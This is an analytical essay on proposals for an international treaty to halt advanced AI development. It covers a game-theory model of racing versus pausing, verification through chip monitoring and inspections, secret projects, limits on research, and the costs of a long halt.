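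The treaty's proponents concede that a five-year halt might substantially reduce the risk. They want a treaty that permits a much longer halt because nobody knows how hard alignment will be, and governments can end the halt early if alignment proves easier than expected.

They give several reasons for not waiting until AI looks more dangerous:

- Developers can't predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so they may pass the danger point before anyone notices.
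- Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it, as well as what they train next. This requires much more intrusive monitoring.
- AI that can do AI research could find more efficient algorithms, which would make up for limits on chips.
- The number of chips grows every year, and governments may start building secret data centres.

*The Closing Window* (2026), by researchers at the same institute, returns to this problem and examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they wanted to.

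The argument about AI research has become stronger since the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 did not obviously help much towards superintelligence, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest AI now speeds up frontier research considerably. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, a treaty signed now would have to control what existing models do as well as what companies train. That supports their warning about delay, but it also means their draft is already partly out of date.

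The authors admit that the political will for the full treaty does not exist, and they propose working towards it in stages, starting with transparency and trust-building measures. The US–China hotline for AI incidents would fit the first stage. But Trump rejected cooperation with China on AI safety a few weeks later, which suggests that the next stages will be much harder.

### When stopping is in a country's own interest

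Critics of a treaty often describe AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is true only if governments do not fear catastrophe enough. Two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute.

The model has two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. A country gets 1 if it safely builds superintelligence first, and 1 − *W* if its rival safely does so, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both countries get −*C*. The chance of losing control is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

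For example, suppose that the countries are equally capable and the loser gets nothing, so *W* is 1. If both race or both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance rises to 82% under the model's setting for low technological uncertainty. The table shows what a country can expect at three values of *C*.

| Its own choice | Its rival's choice | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
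|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Pause | Race | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Race | Race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 4, a country that races alone has an 82% chance of winning, and the win is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 4, or 0.25. It can therefore expect about 0.20, compared with 0.50 if it pauses too. If its rival races, it can expect −0.18 by racing and −0.31 by pausing. Each country therefore prefers to do whatever the other does.

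When *C* is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, even though both would be better off if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics describe. When *C* is 10, pausing is better even if the rival races.

A mutual pause is stable if neither country would gain by breaking it, which requires, for each of them:

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1

Here *s*, the chance that a racer who wins keeps control, is 0.85, and *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. *B*, which measures how much racing helps against a country that pauses, is 1.5 in this example. The condition becomes *C* ≥ 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.59.

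The laggard is harder to persuade to pause. If the frontrunner would have a 73% chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, it will keep to a mutual pause if *C* is at least 0.4, but the laggard will do so only if *C* is at least 2.8. Reducing the winner's advantage, *W*, makes both more willing to pause. When the countries are equal, halving *W* lowers the required *C* from 1.59 to 0.29. The United States could therefore make a pause more attractive to China by credibly promising to share the benefits of AI, much as Salib would offer to relax chip controls.

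### What the model assumes

Roussel and colleagues leave verification out of the model, though they accept that its absence could prevent a moratorium that both sides want. When *C* is 4, a country should pause if it thinks there is at least a 31% chance that its rival will pause too. Inspectors would therefore need to make cheating unlikely enough to keep each side's estimate at or above 31%, but they would not need to rule it out.

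The model also assumes that both governments agree about how bad a catastrophe would be and how likely racing is to cause it. If one government thought racing carried only a 1% risk but still expected the same gain in speed, it would keep to a mutual pause only if its *C* were at least about 38. The paper leaves differing beliefs for future work. It cites opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and the founding of government safety institutes as evidence that fear of AI is rising. But the American government's later rejection of global governance shows that this trend can stall or reverse.

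The most generous assumption about a mutual pause is that it removes all the risk and still ends with one country safely building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues do not promise that. The benefit would be smaller if the pause left some risk, or if it collapsed and the race resumed.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler example. A country might expect a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. It has a reason to race if its rival races. But if its rival goes slowly, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which may well outweigh the advantage of winning. Carlsmith adds that a leader who does not believe in the danger may race regardless and may not want an agreement.

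### Carlsmith's forms of restraint

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith names three things that would make advanced AI safer: better safety techniques, accurate assessment of risk, and restraint in development. His 2026 essay examines several forms of restraint, the most ambitious of which is a treaty.

| Form | What it can achieve | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A leading developer uses up its lead | One careful developer gets time for safety work without anyone's permission | The time is short, and developers may race harder to get a lead |
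| A developer drops out of the race | It can put its resources into safety research that everyone can use | The developers who remain pose the same danger |
| A government regulates its own companies | Rivals in one country slow down together and can keep their secrets from one another | Companies in other countries continue |
| Countries agree on limits | Restraint could cover every leading developer | Members may cheat, other countries may refuse to join, and inspections may reveal secrets |
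| One country or coalition imposes limits on others | It does not need everyone's consent | It could lead to war or give one side lasting dominance |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about national regulation. Aviation regulators certify aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could similarly approve or reject a company's safety case without controlling the technology.

This is much harder between rival countries. If the United States wanted permission to train a stronger model, it would have to explain its methods to an international body, and some of its staff might pass them to China. A secret Chinese project could then use them. Carlsmith considers this a serious obstacle to any agreement that lets development resume in steps.

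The draft treaty avoids much of the problem while the halt lasts, because developers may use only methods on an approved list. The problem would return when governments wanted to lift the halt, since someone would then have to judge new methods on models near the danger level. The proposed solution is a shared international project, which would require the two countries to reveal their secrets to each other.

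Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could probably prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips, and he expects those to be the most valuable years for alignment research. He is much less confident that a coalition could prevent it for decades. He disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to abandon technical work and concentrate on a ban.

### Better algorithms could defeat the limits

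If algorithms keep improving, inspectors will have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, while Ho and colleagues later estimated that it grows about sixfold. The table shows how far the 16-chip threshold would have to fall for the rule to stay as strict as it was at the start.

| Time without limits on research | At a threefold yearly gain | At a sixfold yearly gain |
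|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 chips | 16 chips |
| One year | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Two years | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Three years | 0.6 | 0.07 |

Without restrictions on research, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers within three years, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Their treaty would therefore restrict research. If there was a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately lower the limits for thirty days, but the United States and China would have to approve a longer change. At the sixfold rate, the main limit would have to fall from 10^24 to about 1.7 × 10^23 after one year to stay equally strict.

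A halt would slow research, but progress sometimes comes in large steps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 7.2. An approach that needed far fewer chips could defeat the treaty with little warning, a possibility its proposers acknowledge.

### Secret projects

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can easily find sites with 100,000 AI chips and can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. At the speed they assume, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could break the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about twelve days, but it would need more than three years to reach 10^26 and match the largest training runs.

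Such a project becomes more dangerous if its researchers keep finding better algorithms. Carlsmith calculates that if the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years. With a hundredth, it would take about four and a half years. He expects research to slow during a pause, but AI could speed it up.

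To detect violations of the treaty, the United States and China would use satellites and other intelligence, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block inspections of its own sites. A refusal would arouse suspicion but would not prove a violation.

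The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. That treaty had no effective means of verification. A large AI project is easier to detect because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, but a small group working only on algorithms might be as hard to find as a biological laboratory.

### Policing research

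Some of the people most able to work on forbidden algorithms would be easy to identify. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies and only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview them, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments could also pay them to do something else, as an international programme did for Soviet nuclear scientists in the 1990s.

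But many more people could contribute, since about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences. Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident nobody was working on forbidden algorithms would require "extremely scary" surveillance, much more so than monitoring chips. The legal basis is also uncertain in the United States. The proposal cites a law that makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone discovers it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that law violates free speech.

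According to the proposal, the law would not have to catch everyone, because most researchers want legal, paid work and a ban on funding and publishing would remove most of their reasons to continue. This argument is convincing for ordinary researchers, but the ban would not stop a government that ran its own secret programme.

Safety research and capabilities research also overlap. A better way to make a model follow instructions may also make the model more useful. The treaty would allow some of this work under supervision, but officials would have to decide which methods were too dangerous to study. If they were too cautious, they could block the safety research that the halt is meant to make time for.

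Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* makes the related criticism that computing limits block helpful abilities along with dangerous ones. It proposes limiting mainly AI's ability to do AI research. That would preserve more of the benefits, but inspectors would often learn only after training that a model had exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a limit on computation to avoid this problem.

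### Who would hold the power?

The treaty would give two governments a veto over AI development everywhere, along with lists of chips, data centres and researchers. An authoritarian government could use those lists to watch its opponents.

Scher and colleagues answer that continuing AI development is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and controllable. If it is far off, the treaty would create new powers to prevent something that is not imminent.

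Carlsmith worries most about versions in which all AI development moves into one project, or in which one country uses military superiority to enforce the rules. The draft is less dangerous in this respect, since companies keep their chips and the inspectors don't build AI. He also suggests sharing oversight among several bodies and having their powers expire unless governments renew them. The draft instead keeps its council as small as possible so that the council can change the rules quickly.

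He also thinks that supporters of restraint too often ignore the risk of helping authoritarian governments catch up. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead. Losing that lead would be most dangerous if the halt ended and the race started again.

### A halt that never ends

The draft requires the United States and China to both agree before the coalition changes its policy, so either could keep the halt in place even if the other wanted to end it. Officials who run the inspections might also be slow to declare their own work unnecessary. If scientists keep disagreeing about alignment as much as they do now, they may never reach the consensus that the 2025 signatories asked for.

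A long halt has drawbacks even if it works. Carlsmith uses a 0.1% yearly chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics, which adds up to about 3% over thirty years. He also uses an average death rate of 0.75% a year, at which about a fifth of the people alive at the start would die in that time. He concludes that the first few years of a well-run halt are easy to justify, but that governments should keep comparing the yearly fall in AI risk with the yearly harm from waiting. Requiring near-certainty before ending the halt could prolong it long after it had stopped doing good.

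The length of the halt also depends on who does the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people are intelligent enough to solve alignment and recommend enhancing human intelligence first. Carlsmith expects most biological methods to take more than a decade. He would rather use AI to automate alignment research, which could be much faster but requires access to capable models and plenty of chips. A treaty written for one of these plans could obstruct the other.

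Carlsmith would prefer a system that approves development one step at a time and adjusts its standards if secret projects begin to catch up. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof similarly argues that a pause does not give people the most time at the critical stages. He recommends adjustable limits on the computing power used for AI research, combined with a tax on deploying highly capable models.

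The treaty seems more likely to collapse early than to last indefinitely. A new president could withdraw, someone could discover a secret project, or algorithms could improve until inspectors could no longer keep up. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders may have to compare the risk of a secret project with the risk of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. If the treaty ended after five years, its value would depend on how much alignment research people had done by then.
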